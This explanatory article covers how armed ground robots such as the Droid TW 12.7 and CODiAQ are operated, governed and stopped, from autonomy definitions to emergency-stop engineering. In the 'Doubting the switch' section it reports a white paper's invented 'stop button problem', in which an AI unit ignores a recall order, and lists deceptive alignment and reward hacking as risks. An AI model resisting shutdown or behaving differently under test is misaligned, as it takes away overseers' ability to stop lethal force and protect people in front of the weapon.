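# How armed military and police robots are controlled, overridden and shut down

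## Armed ground robots and the people who operate them

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed machine that moves over land on legs, wheels or tracks and carries a weapon. Ukraine sends such robots into battle against Russian troops. American special operations units have ordered trials of a four-legged one with a grenade launcher, and the Chinese army has shown one with a rifle. In 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman by sending in a ground robot with an explosive charge. Usually a person some distance away drives the machine and fires its weapon, looking through cameras and sending commands by radio. Control depends on the radio link, the software aboard the robot, how quickly the operator can react, and who has the authority to order a stop.

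### The machines

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, and US bases already use unarmed ones for perimeter patrols. In August 2024 the US Army put a gun on one at Fort Drum, New York, during an exercise on shooting down small drones. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested* described a small turret with an AR-15-type rifle, a large electro-optical sight and a laser aiming device, and people who seemed to be controlling the gun from tablets. A month later the Army tested an armed Vision 60 in Saudi Arabia. An Army spokesman told Military.com that the gun fired at several static targets on the ground. The site's article, *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East*, had first described this as an anti-drone test and was later corrected. Marine special operations troops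 have also evaluated rifle-armed Vision 60s, and conventional Marine units have tried a different robot dog with an anti-armour rocket launcher. These were all experiments, and the Army said such demonstrations don't necessarily lead to a formal programme.

CODiAQ, short for Controller-Operated Direct-Action Quadruped, is further along. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Skyborne Technologies builds it on the Vision 60 and adds a 40 mm grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun. The trade magazine HeliOps reported that Skyborne won a $6.5 million contract in 2026 for 14 robots and 28 weapons, with operator training and two years of support. A Pentagon office that oversees special operations is funding the contract, and units within US Special Operations Command and one foreign ally asked for the evaluations. After Army safety testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the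 Pentagon gave the robot a limited safety release, which lets troops use it in operational tests and "combat evaluations". The government's programme manager, Michael Trexler, planned to hand over the robots and give operators live-fire training in October 2026, with the evaluations to be built around that event. However, Militarnyi's *U.S. Special Operations Forces to Test CODiAQ Assault Robot Dog* described the system as being at an early stage of development.

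Public information is scarcest for China. In May 2024 the People's Liberation Army brought a robot dog armed with a version of its standard QBZ-95 assault rifle to an exercise in Cambodia, where the robot joined infantry in breaching drills. This was a display, so it is weak evidence that Chinese units have such robots for use.

Armed ground robots are used in combat mainly in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces carried out more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in a single month, according to a count by the defence minister reported by the Lowy Institute. Much of the robots' work is hauling supplies and evacuating the wounded, but a growing number carry heavy machine guns. The best documented of these is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle from the Ukrainian company DevDroid with a 12.7 mm M2 Browning on a remotely controlled turret. The defence ministry approved it for service in late 2024. Footage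 from a Ukrainian brigade in December 2025 showed one destroying a Russian armoured carrier and killing the troops riding on it during a night assault near Kostyantynivka, Army Recognition reported.

The figures in the table come from the makers, except for the Droid's speed and range, which come from an exporter's catalogue page, Spetstechnoexport's *Droid TW-12.7*. The figures for the American robots come from Ghost Robotics' *Vision 60 statistics* and *Versatility in Motion*, and Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ*. DevDroid gave the Droid's price and ammunition load to Euromaidan Press for *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025).

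| Robot | Weight | Speed | Endurance | Weapon | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision 60 | 51 kg | 0.9 m/s walking, 3 m/s at most | about 3 hours or 10 km walking; 21 hours on standby | AR-15-type rifle, in US tests | – | armed version in trials |
| CODiAQ | 66 kg with loaded grenade launcher | – | 2 hours 15 minutes | 40 mm grenade launcher or 12-gauge shotgun | $6.5 million for 14, with weapons, training and support | cleared for trials |
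| Chinese robot dog | – | – | – | QBZ-95-type rifle | – | shown at an exercise |
| Droid TW 12.7 | – | 7 km/h (1.9 m/s) | 25 km range | 12.7 mm machine gun, 300 rounds | $26,000 to $29,000 | in combat |

The CODiAQ contract works out to about $464,000 for each of its 14 robots, at least sixteen times the price of a Droid. That figure overstates the price of Skyborne's robot, because the contract also pays for development, spare weapons and two years of upkeep. Still, a Ukrainian brigade can afford to lose a Droid, so it can take more risks with one. A Vision 60 ordinarily walks more slowly than a person strolling, which gives an operator time to stop it from walking somewhere but doesn't make its gun any easier to stop.

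### Forty-five days at an intersection

In 2025 NC13, a Ukrainian company that specialises in attack robots, used a single Droid TW 12.7 in place of an infantry post for a month and a half. The post covered an intersection that Russian troops kept trying to get through. NC13 was part of the 3rd Assault Brigade and was led by Mykola Zinkevych, whose callsign is "Makar".

In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, said aerial drones watched the approaches and sent back what they saw in real time. Once a threat was confirmed, the spokesperson said, the operator, some 10 kilometres away, received a signal and fired the machine gun at the target. "Only the UGV system was present at the position," Zinkevych said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its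 lone gun-toting robot fought off* (a UGV is an uncrewed ground vehicle). The corps reported no Ukrainian losses in a statement carried in ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025).

Detailed accounts describe the robot regularly leaving the crossroads during the 45 days, but they differ on its schedule. Khomenko's *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* reports that the operator sent it out each morning, and Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it went back under cover each evening. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it went to several positions, each time at the request of a local command post, and that every second day it drove back to a crew about 4 kilometres behind the line. The crew serviced the gun, reloaded it and charged the batteries, which took four hours at first and two once the unit had bought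 spare batteries with its own money. These versions can all be true if the robot hid nearby overnight and made the longer trip only for servicing. In that case, something else, presumably the aerial drones and neighbouring positions, had to cover the intersection while it was away.

The sources also disagree about the date, though autumn 2025 fits the evidence best. The corps spokesperson placed the operation in the summer of 2025, and Business Insider placed it in December. December can't be right, because Khomenko was already citing reports of the completed mission from 15 November. Summer is doubtful because NC13 was formed only in August or September, and because Zinkevych's account, which Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks* relayed from The Telegraph, includes fighting in snow.

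The same account says Russian groups used fog, rain and snow to creep forward while aerial drones could not scout, and met the robot's fire each time. If so, drone crews could not have spotted targets for the robot's operator in that weather, and the operator would have had to find, identify and fire on them using the robot's own sensors.

All of this comes from the unit, its corps or the manufacturer, and each has reasons to promote the robot. DevDroid sells it, and NC13 raises donations to develop more. Nasha Niva's claim that the Russians never realised they were fighting a machine is also hard to reconcile with Khomenko's report that they tried several times to destroy it. The core of the story is believable, partly because the robot's job was so narrow. One gun covered a known piece of ground, and people chose every target. The corps spokesperson complained that there was never enough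 battery charge or ammunition.

The Droid takes the crew of an ordinary M2 Browning, three or four soldiers by Zinkevych's count, away from the gun, but it still needs an operator, someone to watch the drone feeds and a crew to service it. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025), an interview for the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, Zinkevych said that it is hard to train a machine gunner and harder to train one to work remotely through a turret full of software. NC13's course for robot crews lasts a month and a half. The company has also attacked with up to five robots at once, which gives its operators more to keep track of.

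### From sensor to trigger

Judging from the corps' account and the Droid's equipment, firing a single shot from that intersection involves roughly these steps. A camera on an aerial drone picks up movement. Someone watching the video judges that the figures are Russian soldiers and alerts the robot's operator. The operator uses a tablet or gamepad to turn the turret until the figures appear in the Droid's thermal imager, and a ballistic calculator helps correct the aim. The operator then gives the command to fire, which travels over a radio, mobile-phone or satellite link to the robot, whose electronics fire the gun. Video comes back over the same link, and the operator decides whether to fire again.

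In this example, people decide what the figures are, whether to attack them, and when to fire. Degrees of autonomy differ in which of these decisions software makes. The Droid is *remotely operated*, meaning that a person elsewhere drives it and fires its weapon over a communications link. The usual terms for weapons that do more by themselves come from a US Defense Department directive.

If the operator taps one of the figures on the screen and software then keeps the gun on that figure and times the shot, the robot is a *semi-autonomous weapon system*, which engages only targets a human operator has selected. If the operator instead switches the robot on, points it at the road and leaves it to pick out and shoot whoever comes along, it is an *autonomous weapon system*, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. If the operator also has a live view and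 a way to break off the shooting, it is an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, designed so that a person can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A supervised system is still not semi-autonomous, because the software chooses the target and fires even if the operator isn't watching.

None of these terms concerns driving. A robot can find its own way up a staircase while a person makes every decision about its gun. When Skyborne Technologies (2025) advertised that CODiAQ "operates autonomously", it was describing how the robot frees the operator from steering. CODiAQ also has software that recognises and tracks targets. If the software only suggests targets and the operator selects them, the weapon is semi-autonomous at most.

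Sales literature can leave unclear whether the operator or the software chooses targets, which is the most important distinction. Spetstechnoexport lists the Droid's guidance as "manual and AI-assisted automatic targeting". That could mean software that follows a target the operator has chosen, or software that finds targets itself. The hardware might be identical in both cases, so a software update could make a remotely operated robot autonomous.

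For now, NC13 chooses to limit how much its robots do on their own. "Our unit is partly autonomy haters," Zinkevych said in dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky* (the last word refers to soldiers who had left their units without leave). Zinkevych accepts software that helps with aiming or watching a sector, but rejects software that decides to attack or drives the robot across the battlefield. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that another reason for caution is that Ukrainian forces fight in places where civilians, including children and elderly people, still live. These are good reasons, but the limits are a policy, and another commander with the same robot could set different ones.

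### Five things "stop" can mean

Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute. Suppose the operator at the intersection likewise sees the figures raise their hands and wants to *call off the attack*. With a remotely operated gun, the operator only has to stop firing. With a semi-autonomous or autonomous one, the operator has to cancel an engagement that software is already carrying out, and the cancellation has to arrive before the next shot. Rounds already fired can't be recalled in either case. The robot stays armed, powered on and able to move, which the operator needs in order to keep watching the prisoners.

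*Halting movement*, the usual idea of stopping a robot, protects a soldier about to be run over by a tracked vehicle, but it doesn't stop the gun from firing. A stationary Droid is still a machine-gun post, which is how it was used at the intersection.

*Weapon safing*, by contrast, prevents the weapon from firing, whether or not the robot can still move. A crew would want the weapon safed before walking up to the Droid to reload it, but would want the robot to remain drivable so that it could get back to them.

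*Cutting power* is often the surest way to stop a factory machine, but it causes problems on a battlefield robot. The cameras and radio lose power along with the motors, so the operator can no longer see what is happening or send another command. A four-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, and a 66-kilogram CODiAQ that loses power on a staircase is a danger to anyone below. The gun may also still have a round in the chamber. Without electricity the turret may be unable to fire it, depending on the design, but a soldier who finds the robot can still take the gun off and use it.

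That last possibility is why an army might want to *disable the machine for good*, by destroying it or by wiping the software and codes it needs to run. A captured Droid would then be of little use as a robot to whoever took it. The other four kinds of stop are reversible, so an operator who halts the wrong robot can start it again. Permanently disabling the wrong one would remove the gun covering the intersection, perhaps in the middle of an attack, and anyone else who managed to send the same command could do the same.

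## Three views on how far a human must control an armed robot

Lawyers, officials and campaigners disagree about how far anyone should rely on a stop command. Many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, think a person should supervise an autonomous weapon while it operates and be able to stop it in time. US policy lets commanders exercise much of their judgment beforehand, when they test the weapon, set its orders and limit where and for how long it operates. Others argue that nobody can count on stopping such a weapon, so governments should ban those that select people as targets.

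None of these positions would outlaw the Droid TW 12.7 as NC13 used it at the intersection, because people chose every target. They differ over what could come next, such as a software update that would let the same robot pick out and shoot anyone who came up the road while its operator watched and could still switch it off.

### A person watching every attack

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that the user of an autonomous weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck". This is because the weapon fires when its sensors pick up something that matches a stored description, or *target profile*, such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature. But the law of war requires the people carrying out an attack to check that the target is military, weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military gain, and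 call off the attack if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who activated the updated Droid at dawn would have to make those judgments for every shot it might fire until it returned to cover.

Surrender looks like the hardest case. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands moves much like one about to shoulder a rifle, and a sensor may not distinguish them. The law allows an attack only on the second, and a person can go from lawful target to protected prisoner within seconds. This problem already arises with ground robots, as it did when the three Russians surrendered to one near Lyman.

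Diplomats and campaigners often call the remedy *meaningful human control*. The term has no agreed definition, but "meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only. An operator who has a stop button but a frozen video feed lacks meaningful control, as does one who approves so many targets that there is no time to look at any of them. Under the ICRC's requirements, the operator must understand what the weapon will do, see what is happening around it and have time to step in, and the weapon must respond.

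The ICRC wants a treaty that would also narrow the supervisor's job. Under it, autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. They could operate only where there are no civilians, within a limited area, for a limited time and for a limited number of engagements. Each limit reduces the number of situations the user has to foresee. For example, a weapon that listens for a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for a model of utility truck that soldiers have borrowed could easily hit another truck of that model full of fleeing civilians.

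Under these rules, an updated Droid could fire by itself on an armoured carrier like the one destroyed near Kostyantynivka, provided no civilians were nearby. It couldn't fire by itself on infantry, which would rule out most of the job the robot did at the intersection.

The ICRC is asking armed forces to keep doing what they mostly do already, which gives its position some support. Almost all autonomous weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, and many are fixed in place. Typical examples are guns that defend ships against missiles and systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. However, an incoming missile is much easier to recognise than a hostile person on a village road, so we can learn little from these weapons about how well supervision would work for an armed ground robot.

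The ICRC also allows an exception. It asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", and where supervision isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. A robot hunting tanks could therefore lawfully be out of contact for a while. To prevent abuse, the ICRC argues that a self-deactivation feature alone doesn't satisfy the attacker's duty of care, and that if a weapon people could stop would also have worked, the attacker may have to use it instead. An army couldn't choose a weapon too fast for anyone to stop and then argue that stopping it wasn't feasible.

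In 2022, a group of 70 states stressed "the necessity for human beings to exert appropriate control, judgment and involvement" when using weapons. In November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules on machines that kill without human control. But the UN conference agreed only to work on a possible accord until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

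### Judging in advance

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deliberately uses "judgment" instead of "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the US government considers "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it could imply that a weapon depends on constant human input.

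They quote the US delegation's argument at the UN talks that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still be "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system". That operator would be exercising little judgment, if any. But the delegation also said that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation."

This is a good argument, and it applies even to the remotely operated Droid. If its operator simply trusted the signal that a threat was confirmed, the people watching the drone feeds had done most of the judging, and the operator added little by firing. Another commander might study the road for a week, learn that no civilians use it, and set an autonomous robot to cover 200 metres of it for two hours. That commander may have thought harder than the Droid's operator about who would be killed.

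The directive sets several requirements in place of having a person approve each shot. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Operators need clear information about what the weapon is doing and a clear way to deactivate it. Firlej and Taeihagh call trust in the machine's performance *indirect control* and the operator's power to override it *direct control*. US policy relies mainly on indirect control, but the requirement to end the engagement or get operator input restores direct control when something goes wrong.

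The think tank CNAS (2021) applied similar reasoning when it proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions in war. The principles are meant to preserve human judgment and responsibility and to make loss of control and unintended engagements less likely.

The military case for this approach is largely about jamming and speed. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown that AI-enabled weapons were necessary because of "the way electronic warfare can disrupt remotely-piloted systems". If Russian jammers cut off a remotely operated Droid, its operator can't fire it and the soldiers counting on it lose their gun at the intersection, but an autonomous Droid could keep shooting.

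The argument from speed is that some attacks arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons from its top-level review if they defend against such attacks and shoot at objects rather than people. Among ground robots, the argument best fits the armed Vision 60 that the Army tested against small drones at Fort Drum. It is much weaker for the Droid, because soldiers walking towards a machine gun usually give its operator more time than a diving drone does.

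The argument from jamming also has a problem, because a robot that must "obtain additional operator input" needs the link that the enemy is jamming. Cut off from its operator, it can comply with the directive only by ending the engagement, which leaves the intersection without a gun. If its orders still cover what it sees and it keeps firing, nobody can stop it when the people on the road raise their hands. More autonomy lets the army keep using the robot during jamming, but the army must accept that it may be unable to stop the weapon for a while.

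The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. It says that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The "appropriate" level of judgment remains vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for passing up the chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. In another paper, CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase hadn't changed and had been central to the American position at the UN. One reason to keep it flexible is that a gun that shoots down missiles and a robot that fights infantry need different kinds of supervision. But such a loose standard makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a commander has fallen short of it.

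Under current policy, the updated Droid would need approval from senior officials because it would select people as targets. It might well be approved, since the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare points out. The directive's wording may also change soon, as the White House ordered a review of it in 2026 (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). In September the defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

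### Doubting the switch

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper responding to draft text from the UN talks, gives technical reasons to distrust any stop function. Colijn and Podar argue that autonomous weapons have to use machine learning to sort the world into categories, and that nobody properly understands how such software reaches its results. Testing doesn't solve this, they argue, because testers can't measure what they don't know to look for. They conclude, "We can't reliably control Autonomous Weapons Systems".

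One of the nine risks the paper lists is the "stop button problem", in which an AI system pursuing a goal treats a shutdown command as interference and resists it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a unit has orders to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, commanders try to recall the unit, but it ignores them because leaving would conflict with its orders.

Colijn and Podar invented this scenario and the others in the paper, and they give no example of an armed robot doing such a thing. They ask for international consensus and adaptable oversight but don't call for a ban. Campaign groups do call for one. Stop Killer Robots, for example, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people.

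Landmines are the campaigners' best precedent. A mine that explodes under whoever steps on it is a very crude autonomous weapon. The ICRC recounts that in 1996 governments agreed on fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay live, which worked somewhat like stop functions. Most governments soon judged these measures inadequate for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon, as with lasers designed to blind people, which explains why the campaigners are in a hurry. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

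The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, so its position overlaps with the campaigners', but its reasons have less to do with whether a human can stop the weapon. It doubts that a target profile can capture all the signs that a person is surrendering, wounded or a civilian. It also finds such weapons ethically unacceptable, and that objection would remain even if the stop button always worked.

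The table shows how far the nine risks in Colijn and Podar's white paper apply to robots that armies now use or test, such as the Droid and CODiAQ. The Droid's software helps with aiming and possibly with tracking. CODiAQ's also recognises targets, and Skyborne presumably trained it on example images, as is usual.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Today's ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Nobody can say why the software marked a figure as a target | Applies to target recognition |
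| Immeasurability | Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for | Applies, especially if software keeps learning in the field |
| Degradation | Accuracy falls as uniforms, seasons or tactics change | Applies to target recognition |
| No grasp of human values | Software can't weigh a surrender or a child nearby | Applies if software decides when to fire |
| Goal misgeneralisation | In a new setting, software pursues something its developers didn't intend | Possible in a mild form, such as flagging anyone who carries a long object |
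| Reward hacking | Software achieves a high score and misses the purpose behind it | Mainly a hazard in training |
| Specification gaming | Software finds a loophole in its rules | Unlikely unless the software makes plans |
| Stop button problem | Software resists shutdown | Unlikely unless the software makes plans |
| Deceptive alignment | Software behaves well in tests and differently in use | Unlikely unless the software makes plans |

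Current risks come mostly from recognition errors, which matter even when a person selects every target. Software trained on summer footage might label a farmer in a heavy winter coat as a soldier. A tired operator might believe the label, and a stop button helps only if the operator notices the mistake.

To resist a shutdown, a robot's software must represent the shutdown as an obstacle and have some way around it. Bad recognition alone is not enough. A Droid that fires when its operator sends a command can do neither. This would change if a developer put an AI agent that makes its own plans in charge of the robot, so the risk is worth taking seriously in future designs. In the robots of 2026, though, a stop is much more likely to fail because of a broken link or an operator who acts too late.

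Some experts think fear has distorted the debate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* quotes the robotics professor and former fighter pilot Cummings, who complained of "a lack of technical literacy and emotional rhetoric". The white paper deserves some of that criticism because it doesn't distinguish software that misreads an image from software that disobeys its commanders. But the campaigners' case doesn't depend on robots disobeying. If ordinary faults often prevent a person from stopping the gun, the people in front of it are in just as much danger.

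A ban would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector who examined a Droid's gun and cameras would learn little about whether a person or software chooses its targets.

### What they agree on

The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Countries in the UN expert group agreed in 2018 that humans must remain responsible for weapons and the use of force, according to an ICRC statement. The group's 2023 report went further and confirmed that control is needed to comply with international law, according to an ICRC submission to the UN secretary-general.

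All sides also want people to be able to switch these weapons off. The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Colijn and Podar think the diplomats' emphasis on human control is a step in the right direction but may not be enough. The Pentagon and the ICRC both want to limit where and for how long a weapon operates, and both expect enemies to interfere with it. The main difference is that the ICRC would write specific limits into a treaty for everyone, while the Pentagon leaves them largely to the people who approve and command each weapon.

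The dispute is also limited to certain kinds of autonomy. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

### Four questions of fact

Part of the remaining disagreement is moral, and better engineering won't settle it. Much of the rest depends on four questions that have factual answers, at least for a given robot in a given place.

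A person 10 kilometres away can supervise a robot only while the link works. If links fail often, the ICRC's preferred arrangement becomes impractical on many battlefields, and its fallback of a weapon that neutralises itself becomes more important. The Pentagon's supporters treat the same failures as a reason for more autonomy, while campaigners treat them as a reason never to deploy the weapon. What the robot does with its gun when the link is down therefore matters as much as how often links fail.

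An operator supervising an attack has to notice that something has changed, understand it, decide and act before the next burst. Whether a person is quick enough will depend on whether the robot is shooting at drones or guarding a road, and on whether the operator has one robot to watch or five. If people are usually too late, supervision during an attack does little good, and the choice is between relying on limits set beforehand and not using the weapon. If they are usually in time, the ICRC's approach looks practical and the case for dispensing with a supervisor is weaker.

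A remote stop command has to work for authorized people and nobody else. The Department of Defense requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and the ICRC lists hacking among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peace. If an enemy could send the command, they could disable a robot that soldiers depend on, so commanders would have good reason to leave out the command even though it is meant to protect civilians.

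The off switch could belong to the operator, a commander, a government or the manufacturer. The operator is most likely to see a surrender, while a commander may be better placed to stop every robot along a front when a ceasefire begins. A government or manufacturer could disable a robot that had been captured or stolen, although whether manufacturers should have that power is disputed. But someone in a distant office would know the least about what is in front of the gun, and might switch the robot off while soldiers were sheltering behind it.

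## How a stop function is built into a robot and its weapon

An off switch works only if pressing it breaks a circuit inside the robot, no matter who holds the switch. Factory engineers have built such circuits for decades so that a worker whose sleeve is caught in a press can stop it, whatever its control program is doing. Much of that engineering carries over to armed ground robots. But an armed robot may be too far away for its operator to reach, and its gun has to be stopped too.

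### From the button to the motors

Suppose a soldier walking beside a tracked robot carries a wireless stop box. Pressing its red button separates two electrical contacts that normally touch. Engineers prefer contacts that open when the button is pressed, rather than close, because a broken wire has the same effect as a press. The button stays down until someone twists it back out, so the robot doesn't start again if the soldier's hand slips off.

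While the contacts touch, a transmitter in the box keeps sending a message that lets the robot run. When they separate, the message changes or stops, and a receiver on the robot cuts the current to a *safety relay*, a switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. A spring then opens the relay, which cuts power to the motors. Relays can fail, for example when their contacts weld together, so designers often wire two in series so that either one can break the circuit. A button on the robot's body acts on the relay directly, without using the radio, but someone has to get close enough to press it.

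A wheeled robot from the Polish company Husarion has a separate emergency unit that stops the motor drivers at once if it no longer receives the messages it expects (*Lynx EMU*). The unit then latches the emergency stop, unless the owner has turned latching off with a small switch.

How the machine restarts also matters. According to RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, someone has to press a reset button before the company's industrial robot can move after a stop. Burro's *Safety Systems* describes a less strict design for a self-driving cart. The stop button applies the brakes but doesn't cancel the job, so the cart tries to resume it once someone clears the stop. On an armed robot, the same design could make the turret start tracking its last target again when a soldier twists the button back out. Clearing a stop should therefore leave the weapon safed until an operator arms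 it again.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or drops. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine, then cuts their power once it is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine but leaves the power on so the motors can hold their position. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a motor that still has power can start turning again if its controller malfunctions.

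The table applies the categories to the two main kinds of armed ground robot.

| Category | What happens to the motors | Tracked robot on a slope | Four-legged robot on stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power off at once | Coasts, and may roll unless a mechanical brake holds it | Collapses and may tumble |
| 1 | Brake, then power off | Halts, then needs a mechanical brake to stay put | Can try to settle before its legs go limp |
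| 2 | Brake, power stays on | Halts, and the motors hold it | Stands still, balancing |

Category 0 is the crudest kind of stop, but it does not depend on the controller. A controlled stop needs working software, motors and sensors, and a fault in any of these may be the reason someone pressed the button. RobCo uses both kinds. If one of the robot's safety functions triggers, the robot makes a category 1 stop. If the safety system detects an error, the robot makes a category 0 stop, presumably because it can no longer be relied on to brake itself.

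Either would probably work for a Droid TW 12.7 on level ground. It rests on its tracks with or without power, and at its top speed of 7 km/h it wouldn't coast far. The choice matters much more for a legged robot.

### Stopping something that has to balance

One of the most detailed public accounts of how a legged robot stops is about Spot, a four-legged machine made by Boston Dynamics. The company forbids using Spot's arm as a weapon, but an armed robot of similar build would fall in much the same way when stopped.

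Boston Dynamics' *Spot Academia Kit* (2023) states that Spot's emergency stop meets ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. For a Spot with an arm on its back, the company's *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) specifies a category 0 stop. The system responds within 200 milliseconds and cuts power to all the motors, so the legs and arm go limp. The robot sinks down on flat ground but may tip over on a slope or stairs. The manual tells operators to allow at least 1.2 metres in front and behind and 2 metres to each side, and warns that the final position of the limbs is unpredictable.

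That Spot weighs 40.5 kilograms, about 25 kilograms less than a loaded CODiAQ. If it responded as quickly as Spot, a Vision 60 moving at its top speed of 3 metres per second would travel another 60 centimetres before it began to fall.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers developers two software settings. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other makes the robot halt, sit down and then cut power. The second is in effect a category 1 stop, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends it where possible.

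Spot can't always sit before its power is cut, because sitting requires balance and a malfunctioning robot may not be able to balance. If Spot is thrashing after a sensor fault, a command to sit may make it thrash more. A sensible design has the robot sit first when it is working properly and cuts power immediately when it isn't. The design also needs a time limit, after which the relay opens whether or not the robot has sat down.

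Another weakness of the software stop is that, since version 3.3 of Spot's software, developers can run the robot without it. In earlier versions, the motors wouldn't switch on until somebody had set it up. An active hardware stop still blocks the motors, but whether a particular Spot also has a working software stop depends on who configured the robot. An army that buys a general-purpose robot and adds a weapon would need to check after every software update whether the stop functions still work as before.

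The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has a stop button on its rear. According to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the button puts every joint into high damping. The joints then ignore commands but resist being pushed, a bit like a door closer, and the robot may settle to the floor. A separate button in the operator's app cuts power to all the motors. This doesn't lock the legs, so the robot can still slide or roll on a slope. The manual tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre, even on flat ground.

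Putting the button at the back makes sense for an armed robot too, so that nobody has to reach across the muzzle to press it. Rainbow also tells users to save the button for emergencies, because repeated stops add risk by making the robot unstable. Troops might become reluctant to use the stop if it regularly drops an expensive machine on its side during training.

Two-legged robots are even harder to stop safely. Synapticon's page *Humanoid Robot Safety* says that removing motor torque doesn't make such a robot safe, and that no standard safety architecture for humanoids exists yet. Synapticon sells safety technology for robots, so it has an interest in making these claims, but a two-legged robot can indeed fall when its motors lose torque.

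A robot on wheels is less likely than one on legs to fall when a stop cuts its power. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a 140-kilogram robot with two arms that a person operates remotely through an exoskeleton. The team gave it a wheeled base because wheels are more efficient and stable than legs on flat floors. Cutting power to its arms could still be dangerous, since a hand might be holding a heavy object or a person's hand. A robot like this has a use for two kinds of stop, one that freezes the arms in place and one that removes power. Both are also useful on a gun turret, because the barrel may sink under its own weight if the motors lose power and the turret has no brakes. Mecademic's *Safety* warns of the same problem in a small industrial arm, where joints without brakes can slowly lower a tool onto the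 operator.

### A fast car with no true emergency stop

The AutoRally research truck shows how much protection engineers can get without cutting the power. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving truck, one-fifth of normal size, that weighs 22 kilograms and can reach 90 km/h. At that speed it covers 25 metres every second, so its designers gave it three layers of protection.

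One layer is a *deadman relay*, which disconnects the throttle signal. The operator controls it with a button on an ordinary radio-control transmitter, over a radio link separate from the truck's Wi-Fi and onboard computer. The relay also opens if the transmitter's signal deteriorates or the truck's electrical power fails. Another button on the transmitter switches the truck between computer control and manual driving.

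The remaining layer is a software message called a *runstop*. Any program in the system can send one, and so can a button on the operator's laptop or on a separate stop box. Software on the truck combines the latest message from each source, so one request to stop should be enough. The stop box broadcasts to every AutoRally truck in radio range, so one button can stop them all.

Even so, Goldfain and colleagues write that the truck lacks "a true emergency stop that disconnects actuator power" because one would have been too big, cost too much and used too much power. They say that, in practice, the three layers let an operator disable motion and take over without delay.

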